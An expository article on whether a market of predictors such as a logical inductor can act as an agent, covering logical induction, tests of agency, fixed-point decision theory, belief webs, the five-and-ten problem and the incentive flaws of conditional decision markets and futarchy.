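# Whether a market of pure predictors can behave as an agent

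## Markets that price propositions, and what would count as an agent

A prediction market is a market in claims about what is true or what will happen. Some theorists of reasoning model a single reasoner as such a market. Many simple programs, called traders, bet on propositions, and the resulting prices serve as the reasoner's beliefs. The traders gain money only by being right and lose it only by being wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can act, in the sense of pursuing goals, choosing between options and dealing with other agents. The question belongs to decision theory and to agent foundations, the field that tries to define agents mathematically. The answer depends partly on how these markets work and partly on what one calls an agent.

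### Shares, prices and traders

A share in a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose a share in "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow" costs 60 cents. A trader that puts the chance of rain at 75% expects to get 75 cents back on each share, so it has reason to buy. A trader that puts the chance at 40% has reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up, selling pushes it down, and the price settles where the money on the two sides balances, which is why people often read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. A trader's budget limits how far its opinion can move the price. With $6, the buyer can get ten shares, which will be worth $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader that has often been wrong has little left to bet with.

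Real markets fit this reading only roughly. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges for such contracts. Sports prices in the last two days before a result were close to the actual frequencies. Political prices were too close to 50%. For example, a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the result had about an 83% chance of paying out. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices matched outcome frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply close to expiry. So a price is not a probability by definition. The two do coincide in the long run in the theoretical market described next, but this had to be proved.

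### Logical induction

The best-developed model of this kind is a market in mathematical statements, described in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). *Logical Induction* aims to repair a gap in ordinary probability theory, which has no room for uncertainty about logic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Logicians would say this follows from "1+1=2", because they count a mathematical truth as following from any statement. Probability theory requires a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeyed the theory perfectly would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2 before doing any calculation. Reasoners with limited time cannot do this. They have to guess first and calculate later, and the paper aims to describe what good guessing looks like.

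In the model, the market posts a price between 0 and 1 each day for every sentence of some formal language. A deductive process, which is a slowly growing list of established sentences, runs alongside the market. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Prices are good if they are already high for sentences that will later join the list.

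A trader in this setting is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that takes the prices so far, including that day's, and returns orders to buy and sell. The program must run in polynomial time, so its running time may grow from day to day, but not exponentially. The strategy must also be continuous, so a tiny change in the prices can change the orders only slightly.

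Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The purchases cost $3.60 and the sales bring in $1.13, so the trader is down $2.47. The shares of "1+1=2" will pay $4, and the trader will owe nothing on the shares of "1+1≠2". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and ends up 53 cents ahead; if it is false, the trader ends up $1.53 ahead.

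A trader discredits the prices if it can keep gaining forever at limited risk, which one lucky trade does not show. Garrabrant and colleagues make this exact by defining exploitation. Since many sentences remain unsettled on any given day, they value a trader's holdings in every "world" still open, where a world is an assignment of true and false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. Let Tᵢ be the trade on day i, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of the trader's accumulated holdings by day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds open on those days, are bounded below but not above.

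Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than t/2 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least $10 together in every world consistent with that proof.

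A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it, meaning profit from it without limit. Such a market is called a logical inductor, or Garrabrant inductor. The criterion relaxes an older standard of rationality, under which nobody should be able to construct a "Dutch book" against a reasoner, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee a loss. The relaxed criterion permits any finite loss and allows prices to be badly wrong for a long time.

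Many good properties still follow, and most of the proofs have the same shape: if the prices lacked the property, a trader could make money from the lack. If a price swung forever between values below p − ε and values above p + ε, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, making at least 2ε each time, so prices must converge. In the limit they form a consistent probability distribution. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Other theorems cover how the market prices claims about its own prices.

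Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm has four steps.

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. If the program returns a valid strategy within its limit, that is its trade for the day, and otherwise it trades nothing. Trader number k joins on day k.
2. Cap their budgets. Each trader appears in many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any world still open. A copy that never comes near its limit trades exactly as it would have done.
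3. Combine them into one "trading firm". The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain while all its other members together lost at most $2.
4. Find prices at which the firm can hardly gain. On day n the algorithm searches for prices that leave the firm's trade worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Added up over all days, this comes to no more than $1. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

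The last step is to show that such prices exist, and it relies on continuity. A rule can raise each price when the firm would buy at it and lower it when the firm would sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm either does not trade or buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, where it has nothing to gain. The argument would fail for a discontinuous strategy, such as buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above, because the rule would then change every price.

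The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, because it runs a growing number of programs and finds its prices by brute-force search. It is also impossible to calculate in general how long to wait for a good answer. A computable rule for when the price of each provable sentence comes within a given distance of 1 could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical. They also say the algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it does not even choose what to think about.

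### What "purely predictive" means

A component is purely predictive if it gains or loses influence only through the accuracy of its bets, not through how good the outcome is. For example, a trader might sell a share for 90 cents in a market that pays $1 per share if a bridge holds under a heavy load. The trader keeps the 90 cents if the bridge collapses and loses 10 cents if it holds, with no further penalty for the collapse or credit for the safe crossing. A trader with an open position does benefit when events go its way, but only because of the bet, and the opposite bet would reverse its interest.

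The construction doesn't require the traders to want money. The list contains every polynomial-time program that outputs trades. One buys the same share every day regardless of price. Another compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, without assessing whether the sentence is true. Most presumably make nonsensical trades. Because each program has a budget, one that keeps losing reaches its cap and drops out, while one that has gained can make larger trades. This shift of wealth is a form of learning, and it can make the prices look as if shrewd profit-seekers had set them, even if no program in the market represents profit.

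### Three tests of agent-like behaviour

Nothing described so far acts. Prices are numbers, and they have an effect only through an actuator, meaning any part of the world that reads the system's beliefs and acts on them, such as a motor wired to a price. If a market has an actuator, what would the two together have to do to count as an agent?

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations before offering its own. For the dispute about markets, it is more useful to test for three properties of agent-like behaviour: it affects the world, it would change if its consequences changed, and it tends towards some outcome.

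Affecting the world is a low bar. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it has an effect on the water.

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock fails this test of changed consequences because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and heading left 30%, so the mouse heads right. If the ice were so bad that the mouse slid the wrong way three times in four, the odds would swap, and a mouse that had the chance to learn this would head left. It needs that chance because no system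 can respond to a change that doesn't affect anything it observes.

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the clearest statement of the tendency towards an outcome. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley and a tree growing upwards both qualify. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one by a few inches changes where they all come to rest. Flint says this class is wider than that of goal-directed agents. The ball, for example, would roll downhill whatever the consequences, so this test alone is not enough to identify an agent.

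A thermostat affects the world through the heater. It also draws the room towards a set temperature, and does so again after someone opens a window. But it fails the test of changed consequences. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before and now drives the room further from the set temperature. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

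A weather forecast does worse, because it affects what people do but does not steer the weather towards anything. It varies with the evidence, but the test of changed consequences is whether it would also vary if publishing it had different effects. A fixed forecasting program would fail that test, but one that its operators keep refitting to past errors might pass. If forecasts of drought began to prompt cloud seeding, and so brought rain, refitting would lead the program to forecast drought less often, although nobody had given it a goal concerning rain. Much of the argument about markets concerns cases like this one, where a predictor becomes sensitive to consequences through being corrected for accuracy.

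These verdicts are less firm than they look. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any judgement of agency depends on choices about the system: where it ends, which variables count as causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the procedure from Kenton and colleagues, which can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. Behaviour can also hide agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a system may have capacities that its circumstances never let it use, as with a brain whose body cannot carry out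 its intended actions.

The tests are still useful, but anyone applying them has to specify what is being tested. A market offers at least three candidates: a single trader, the whole price-setting system, and that system together with its actuator. These can get different results on the same test. A trader whose program ignores the effects of its bets may fail the test of changed consequences, as the thermostat does, while the market around it passes because it moves influence from one program to another.

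There are five answers to the main question. One is that acting is a kind of self-prediction, in which the system forecasts what it will do and the actuator makes the forecast true. Critics reply that prediction alone cannot choose, because bets on the options not taken are never settled. Others would instead pay components for the results they bring about. Some worry that predictors may steer events even if nobody built them to, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts when people or machines act on it. Sceptics object that such a market only moves agency into its traders without explaining it.

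## The view that a predictor acts by predicting its own actions

A market of predictors can act if one of its prices controls a motor. For example, a robot's beliefs could be market prices, and its motor could run when the price of "the motor will run in the next second" is high and stay off when that price is low. Buyers profit if traders push the price up, because the motor then starts, and sellers profit if traders push it down, because the motor stays off. The market pays traders only for accuracy, but their predictions determine whether the robot moves.

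*FixDT* (Demski, 2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", gives the fullest account of how a predictor could act by predicting its own actions. Demski credits the ideas first of all to Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The proposal grew out of an older puzzle about beliefs that affect their own subject matter. *When wishful thinking works* (AlexMennen, 2018), which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, describes a patient with an ailment that a placebo can cure. The placebo works even on someone who knows what it is, provided they expect it to work, so patients will be right whether or not they expect a cure. Hilary Greaves had raised similar cases in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one of them, a person is about to leap across a chasm, and their chance of getting across equals their confidence that they will, so any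 level of confidence, such as 20% or 90%, would be accurate.

Reaber's *Rational Feedback* analyses such cases with what can be called a response function, which maps the probability a reasoner assigns to an event to the probability the event then has. Suppose you are about to ask a classmate on a date, and the classmate can tell from your manner how confident you are. If 30% confidence would produce a 50% chance of a yes, then 30% is not a rational belief, because you would hold it while knowing that the real chance was 50%. A rational belief must be a fixed point, a probability that the response function leaves unchanged.

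Reaber traces the idea to 1954, when the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether anyone can publish an election forecast that does not refute itself by swaying voters. Herbert Simon pointed out the same year that at least one such forecast exists if the electorate's response is continuous. There may be several, and choosing among them is already close to making a decision. Reaber remarks that an honest forecaster who likes one of the candidates should presumably publish the forecast that gives that candidate the largest share of the vote.

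In another of Reaber's cases, the king of Mars captures you and makes you an "advisor" on whether prisoners should live or die. Each morning you study a prisoner's case history, the king finds out how likely you think an execution is, and the prisoner then dies with exactly that probability. At first you might try to forecast. After many days, Reaber suggests, you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber leaves open whether you would be correct. The king serves as your actuator, and the proposal about the motor is that all action works like this.

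### The two constraints of FixDT

An ordinary reasoner has a probability distribution P, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. A reasoner in FixDT starts with a map f from distributions to distributions, where f(P) describes how likely the reasoner thinks things would be if it believed P. If the reasoner thinks its beliefs make no difference to an event, such as tomorrow's sunrise, f(P) gives that event the same probability whatever P is. Ordinary beliefs are the special case in which f is constant.

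The reasoner then settles on one distribution, subject to two constraints.

- **The epistemic constraint.** P must be a fixed point of the map, so f(P) = P. The reasoner may not hold a belief that, by its own lights, would be inaccurate once held.
- **The instrumental constraint.** Among the fixed points, P must have the highest expected utility. If U(w) measures how good world w is, the reasoner picks the fixed point with the largest value of Σ P(w)U(w), summed over all worlds.

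AlexMennen argues that a reasoner can't really go beyond fixed points and adopt whichever P has the best consequences, accurate or not. A reasoner that adopts P for the sake of f(P) already expects f(P), so its true belief is f(P), and the world will respond with f(f(P)). This argument assumes that the world responds to what the reasoner really expects. But a motor responds to a stored number, and a robot could in principle store 90% there while expecting something else. Demski acknowledges that it can matter how the world detects a reasoner's probabilities, and has no general answer.

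The epistemic constraint also requires that a fixed point exist. If an engineer wires the motor backwards, so that it runs exactly when the robot assigns a probability below 50% to its running, then no belief is accurate. Any belief below 50% makes running certain, and any other belief makes it impossible. Demski excludes such cases by requiring f to be continuous. For a single proposition, if x is the probability the reasoner assigns and f(x) is the probability that results, then f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so a continuous f must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's theorem, which is also used to find the prices of a logical inductor, extends the result to many propositions.

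A continuous map can only approximate the backwards motor. It might stay at 1 until x reaches 49%, then fall steeply to 0 at 51%, which makes 50% a fixed point. Demski defends this restriction as a limit on the reasoner's knowledge of itself, since f is the reasoner's own account of how the world responds and need not be exactly true. Reaber also suggests a physical reason why the motor's response should change gradually, which is that a device that measures beliefs with some error cannot reliably tell two nearly equal beliefs apart.

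### A motor with two stable settings

Suppose the motor runs with probability f(x) = ½ + ½∛(2x − 1), a curve that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in a comment on *FixDT*. Here f(0) = 0, f(½) = ½ and f(1) = 1, so the robot can accurately expect the motor to stay off, to run half the time, or to run for certain.

The 50% belief is accurate but unstable. If the robot's belief is 60%, the motor runs 79% of the time. If the robot corrects its belief to 79%, the motor runs 92% of the time, and further corrections lead to 97% and 99%. Starting from 40%, corrections lead to 21%, 8%, 3% and 1%. Fixed points such as 0% and 100% are attracting, because corrections move nearby beliefs towards them. The fixed point at 50% is repelling, because corrections move nearby beliefs away from it.

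If the robot faces a charging station, with running worth 10 and standing still worth 0, the expected utilities of the three fixed points are 10 for certain running, 5 for the even chance and 0 for staying off. FixDT therefore selects the belief that the motor will run, and the robot drives to the charger. If the robot faces a ledge instead, with running worth −10, FixDT selects the belief that the motor will stay off. The wiring and the list of accurate beliefs are the same in both cases. A robot whose map shows the change from charger to ledge therefore changes its behaviour because the consequences have changed, which is the test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

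An engineer could also make the motor copy the robot's probability exactly, so that f(x) = x. Every probability is then a fixed point, and the epistemic constraint excludes none of them. AlexMennen points out that picking the best fixed point, as FixDT does, is then equivalent to the traditional rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility. But FixDT also covers placebos and chasms, where a belief has effects without any deliberate act in between.

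### How the maps become a market

So far f has been a single map. Demski builds it from many, as a weighted sum f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … with weights that add up to 1. One can read the weights as probabilities of rival hypotheses or as the wealth of rival traders. The second reading fits well because traders in a logical inductor also respond to current prices. At price P, trader i pushes the price towards fᵢ(P) with a force proportional to its wealth. The fixed points of f are the prices at which these pushes cancel out.

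In the motor example, a well-informed trader with 90% of the wealth might have the curve exactly right, while a stubborn trader with the other 10% always insists on 50%. The market's fixed points would then be about 7%, 50% and 93%. At 93%, the informed trader pushes up towards 97% and the stubborn one pulls down towards 50%. The stubborn trader wants a much larger change but has much less money, so the two balance. If the stubborn trader lost its wealth, the outer fixed points would return to 0% and 100%. Demski expects a market could learn attracting fixed points in roughly this way, but doubts that it could learn the others.

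Maps can also express partial knowledge. Suppose one map enforces only a 70% chance of rain, and another enforces only that the street will be wet if and only if it rains. The rain map adjusts whatever distribution it receives until rain has probability 70%, and otherwise changes as little as possible. The street map removes the worlds with rain and a dry street, or a wet street and no rain, but doesn't constrain how likely rain or a wet street is. As long as the reasoner has ruled out neither rain with a wet street nor dry weather with a dry street, the only fixed points of the mixture give both rain and a wet street a probability of 70%, whatever the weights. If the two maps had been ordinary forecasts of 70% and 30%, equal weights would have produced a compromise of 50%. Compatible constraints therefore combine in full, and wealth matters only where traders disagree. This suits a market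 because traders don't need an opinion about everything.

### Doing without a category of actions

Decision theories usually begin with a list of the agent's options. The agent works out its probabilities, then uses them to choose from the list. A theory that also let the agent choose among self-fulfilling beliefs would need two rounds of choice, one for beliefs and another for actions. Demski found this inelegant. Wiring the motor to a belief removes the second round, because settling the probabilities also settles the action.

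FixDT also doesn't need a list of actions. An action is any part of the world that responds to the market's prices, whether or not anyone labelled it an output. Demski's examples are a writer's fingers, which respond to what the writer expects them to type, and a general's troops, who go where the general expects them to go. The troops are further away and less reliable than the fingers, but both count as actions under FixDT.

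The market influences actions and is influenced by observations. A camera, for example, can be added to the market as a map that moves the prices to match what the camera records. Under some further assumptions, as the weight of such a map grows without limit, its effect approaches Bayesian conditioning, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence.

For anyone who thinks a market can be an agent, this is the strongest point in favour of the proposal. If acting required a separate module for choosing what to do, a logical inductor would need a quite different kind of addition. FixDT suggests that wires may be enough to connect it to the world. But the knowledge that used to be in the list of options is now in f, which must correctly represent that this motor responds to this price. Demski says little would be gained if a designer had to write that knowledge in by hand.

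### Belief webs

Richard Ngo's "belief webs" (2026) apply the idea to agents less consistent than the reasoner of FixDT. A belief web models an agent as a network of beliefs in which each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours, although the whole network may contain contradictions. One can picture the links as traders. When the front half of a cat comes round a corner, a trader that specialises in cats raises the price of "the back half will follow" without checking that price against everything else the agent believes. Ngo wants a richer structure than a logical inductor has, with concepts built on other concepts, and presents the framework as a sketch that still lacks its mathematics.

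Actions in a belief web are beliefs that come true because the agent holds them and an actuator responds. For example, a person's nervous system detects the belief "I will move my arm" and moves the arm. Ngo calls this the self-predictive model of action. In the rival model, an agent computes which option has the highest expected utility and then executes it. The self-predictive model does not sharply separate actions from other beliefs. Someone who forms an intention today relies on their future self to remember it and carry it out. A politician's sincere expectation of winning may attract supporters, which makes it a little like an action.

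The two models differ most over people who know what they should do and don't do it. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) discusses Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't because he always procrastinates. If finding the best option were enough to produce the action, he would write the review. On the self-predictive model, what he expects to do depends on his record as well as on his judgement that writing would be best. If he finished one of his last ten reviews, he may put the chance of finishing this one at 10%, and with a response function like the motor's, that belief falls towards zero. Habits likewise persist because people expect them to continue.

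Ngo gives identity a practical role. A former alcoholic who celebrates each anniversary of sobriety and tells their life story as one of recovery is building up the expectation "I don't drink", which helps keep them sober. This view would also explain why even fair criticism can be hard to accept, since it may weaken beliefs that a person relies on to act at all.

The self-predictive model is one of at least two possible explanations of procrastination. An earlier post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, proposed that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself, so it should disappear in anyone with a good enough self-model. Commenters objected that a person can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. The professor, for example, forecasts his own behaviour correctly. The self-predictive model can accommodate this by saying that he has settled on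 an accurate belief with bad consequences when a better one was available. But one commenter offered a rival explanation that needs no self-fulfilling beliefs, in which a person contains two parts with different goals, one that makes plans and one that prefers to stay in bed. Testing between these explanations would require changing what people expect of themselves without changing their goals or their view of the options, then seeing whether their behaviour changed. Ngo's examples are everyday observations that fit the model, and none is a test of this kind.

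Belief webs also differ from FixDT in how they reach a fixed point. A reasoner in FixDT surveys all the fixed points and picks the best. Ngo considers this far too demanding, since it means finding every consistent state of the whole network before doing anything. A belief web is supposed to move gradually towards a good state as "drives" pull on some of its beliefs. Ngo acknowledges that, like the professor, it may get stuck in a stable but poor state.

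### Which self-fulfilling beliefs count as actions

If actions are beliefs, something must distinguish them from other beliefs. Vazquez Nuñez (2026), in *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor believes them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the predictor has learned that it grabs the glass whenever it believes this. "The sun will rise" is not, since the sun will rise whether or not the predictor believes it.

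Vazquez Nuñez points out that the definition is too broad. Suppose that whenever the predictor believes "I will be hydrated", it ends up hydrated. The belief is self-fulfilling, but being hydrated is a consequence of drinking, not an action.

The proposed repair uses a Markov blanket, a concept from probability theory. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of the present as a blanket between the past and the future, since once you know everything about the present, learning about the past tells you nothing more about the future. Vazquez Nuñez looks for a blanket between the predictor's beliefs and its actuator. The actions are the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that, once known, make all the predictor's other beliefs irrelevant to what the actuator will do. The belief about hydration is therefore not an action, because it affects the arm only through the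 belief about grabbing the glass.

This does separate actions from their consequences, but one has to know which part of the world is the actuator before one can say which beliefs are actions, so some of the distinction that FixDT had removed comes back. It also leaves a harder case, which philosophers met when they considered whether intentions are beliefs. David Velleman holds that intentions are beliefs of a particular kind, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* describes as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment". He requires the desire in order to exclude the insomniac, who lies awake because he believes he won't fall asleep. The insomniac's belief makes itself true, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. The Markov blanket does not exclude this case either, because no further belief need stand between the worry and the wakefulness.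 Velleman excludes it by appealing to what the insomniac wants, but a purely predictive component has no wants.

### The choice comes from outside the market

FixDT also depends on something other than prediction. Its epistemic constraint requires only accuracy, which usually leaves several candidates, and its instrumental constraint then uses a utility function to pick one. That function is a part of the theory separate from any traders or prices, and it determines whether the robot goes to the charger.

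In *Free Will XV*, Holton explains Velleman's point about self-fulfilling beliefs, which is that we can be in a position to affirm either of two incompatible propositions and be right whichever we affirm. Velleman takes this to shed light on human freedom. For a market, it means that when either of two predictions would come true if made, the evidence cannot settle which one to make, so accuracy alone cannot select the action.

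The one exception, which Reaber notes, is that a reasoner who wants the most accurate belief possible has reason to prefer fixed points far from 50%. If the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the expected penalty at a fixed point p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the motor runs half the time and zero when it surely runs or surely stays off. A system that chose its beliefs for accuracy would therefore avoid running the motor half the time, but would be indifferent between surely running it and surely leaving it off. If the charger is ahead, the system's predictions are just as accurate when the robot stays where it is until the battery runs flat as when it drives to the charger.

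## The view that prediction alone cannot choose between options

FixDT requires the robot to pick the best self-fulfilling belief, so it needs one forecast of what follows if it believes the motor will run and another of what follows if it believes the motor will stay off. Only one of these forecasts can be tested. If the robot stays where it is, nobody finds out whether driving would have taken it to the charger. Any agent that uses forecasts to choose has this problem, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that a market of pure predictors can act, because a trader can be wrong about an untaken action forever without losing any money.

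### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example for logical inductors comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Each day, an agent designed to maximize its money can take either $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes each option, then takes the one with the higher estimate.

The market produces these figures through conditional bets. A bet conditional on taking the 10 counts only if the agent takes the 10, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Traders can build such a bet from ordinary shares. To bet on B given A at a conditional price of 20%, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells a fifth of a share of "A". At that price the sale pays for the purchase, so if A turns out false and both shares are worthless, the trader neither gains nor loses money.

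Suppose one trader starts with almost all the money in the market. It correctly bets that taking the 5 yields $5, but wrongly bets that taking the 10 yields nothing.

1. The rich trader's bets hold the expected value of the 5 at $5 and that of the 10 at $0.
2. The agent compares the two and takes the 5.
3. The bets on the 5 settle. They were accurate, so the rich trader loses nothing.
4. The market refunds the bets on the 10.
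5. The rich trader has as much money as before, and does the same the next day.

The agent gives up $5 a day forever, although every forecast that the facts ever test is correct.

A better-informed trader can't profit by correcting the price if the rich trader can hold it down. Suppose a conditional share pays as many dollars as the agent receives if the agent takes the 10, and is refunded otherwise. The rich trader will sell any number of these shares at $1. An informed trader with $100 knows that taking the 10 would make each share pay $10, so it buys 100. The price stays at $1, so the agent takes the 5, and the informed trader only gets its $100 back. To profit, it would have to push the price above $5, and for that it needs more money than the rich trader can put against it. It can't easily raise that money on other propositions, because in the construction described by Garrabrant and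 colleagues, the traders as a group can gain hardly anything from the market itself. One trader therefore grows rich mainly from the losses of others, and the rich trader has no losses.

This market still meets the logical induction criterion, since no trader can exploit it. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee good choices. Garrabrant shows only that some logical inductors mislead the agent in this way. An inductor that starts with a different distribution of money among its traders might price the 10 correctly. When a commenter asked whether the rich trader was representative, another commenter replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to follow in detail, so researchers often have to reason about the worst case.

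Another commenter pointed out that the example is easier than the problems it stands for. Anyone can prove that taking the 10 yields $10, so an inductor that respected simple logic and gave proved statements a price of $1 would get it right. But inductors are meant for decisions whose results the agent cannot prove and must guess from experience, and the agent has no experience of options it never takes.

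Agents that act on proofs instead of prices have a similar problem. In logic, "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the 10. An agent that found a proof of this sentence and took the 5 because of it would make the sentence true. Decision theorists call such statements spurious counterfactuals.

### A free veto in decision markets

Economists found this fault in markets designed for people. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on how each option would turn out. The decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the exchange cancels the bets on the others. Hanson calls the political version futarchy. Voters decide how to measure national welfare, and the government uses conditional bets to judge which policies would raise it.

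*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the better forecast. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader to act agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays traders for how much they improve the forecast for the option it chooses.

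If the trader honestly lowers solar to 1/3, the company chooses wind. The exchange cancels the solar market, and the trader earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. But the trader can also report that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, and the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast. Under the example's scoring rule, the trader expects the corrected forecast to score 5/9 and the old one 3/9, a gain of 2/9. The trader loses nothing by lying about wind because that forecast is never tested, and the company ends up with the option the trader considers worse.

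The trader has blocked wind without losing money. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this kind of manipulation costless after the fact, since trades in a cancelled market have no financial effect. The energy trader lies for profit, but the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem can be any program that happens to bet this way, even without a profit motive.

### Why every option needs some probability

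Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no payment rule solves this problem if the decision maker always acts on the forecasts in a fixed way, such as by taking the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result from a single expert to markets. They proved that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for every trader, whatever the final forecast, only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen.

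Suppose that, given some final forecast, the company has no chance of choosing wind, and that two traders agree about solar but disagree about wind. Payments can depend only on the reports, the choice and the outcome of that choice, so both traders expect the same payment for any given report. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other. But their honest reports differ, so honesty cannot be the single best policy for both.

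Abolishing refunds does not solve this problem. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes trading shares in joint outcomes, such as "the company chooses wind and makes a profit", and calculating the conditional probability as a ratio of prices. But if the company chooses solar, the shares in "wind and profit" and "wind and loss" both become worthless, regardless of whether wind would have made a profit.

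Honest incentives are possible if every option has some probability of being chosen. The decision maker divides each payment by the probability of the option taken. A company that chooses wind one time in 100 would multiply the wind payments by 100 when it does. The expected payment is then the same as if wind had its own market that always settled. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant rarely marks, unless it counts for proportionately more when it is marked.

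A decision maker who wants honest forecasts about every option must occasionally choose the one that looks worst. The probability of doing so can be as small as the decision maker likes, as long as it isn't zero.

### Whether conditional prices reveal causes

A related objection applies even to options the agent might well take. A conditional price estimates how things will be if the agent chooses an option, which may differ from what choosing it would cause. For example, a company's share price might be lower if the board fires the chief executive, but only because boards fire chief executives when a company is in trouble. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015, and Dynomight repeated it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) with an example about two coins.

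Suppose traders buy shares in two coins, A and B. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a share in B can be worth more. Someone who pays 80 cents for a share in B makes 20 cents if other traders discover that it always lands heads, because its price then rises and the organiser flips it. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price falls and the buyer gets the 80 cents back.

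Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B soon rose to about 90%. It accepts the result but calls the set-up artificial, because real decision makers rarely know such exact odds or have a decisive fact due to come out just before they choose. Bailey revealed coin B's nature a day before the market closed, so the final prices pointed to the right coin. Dynomight then described a variant in which the market may close at any moment, possibly before anyone knows coin B's nature.

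Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix a market that cancels bets whenever the price is too low. The argument resembles that of Chen and colleagues. Two traders whose beliefs differ only about the cancelled cases expect the same payout from any bet, so their bids cannot reveal the difference.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that the bias occurs only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. Organisers can avoid the bias by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision shortly before taking it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a fresh market at each possible moment, with "wait" as an extra option. Prices conditional on random decisions also avoid it.

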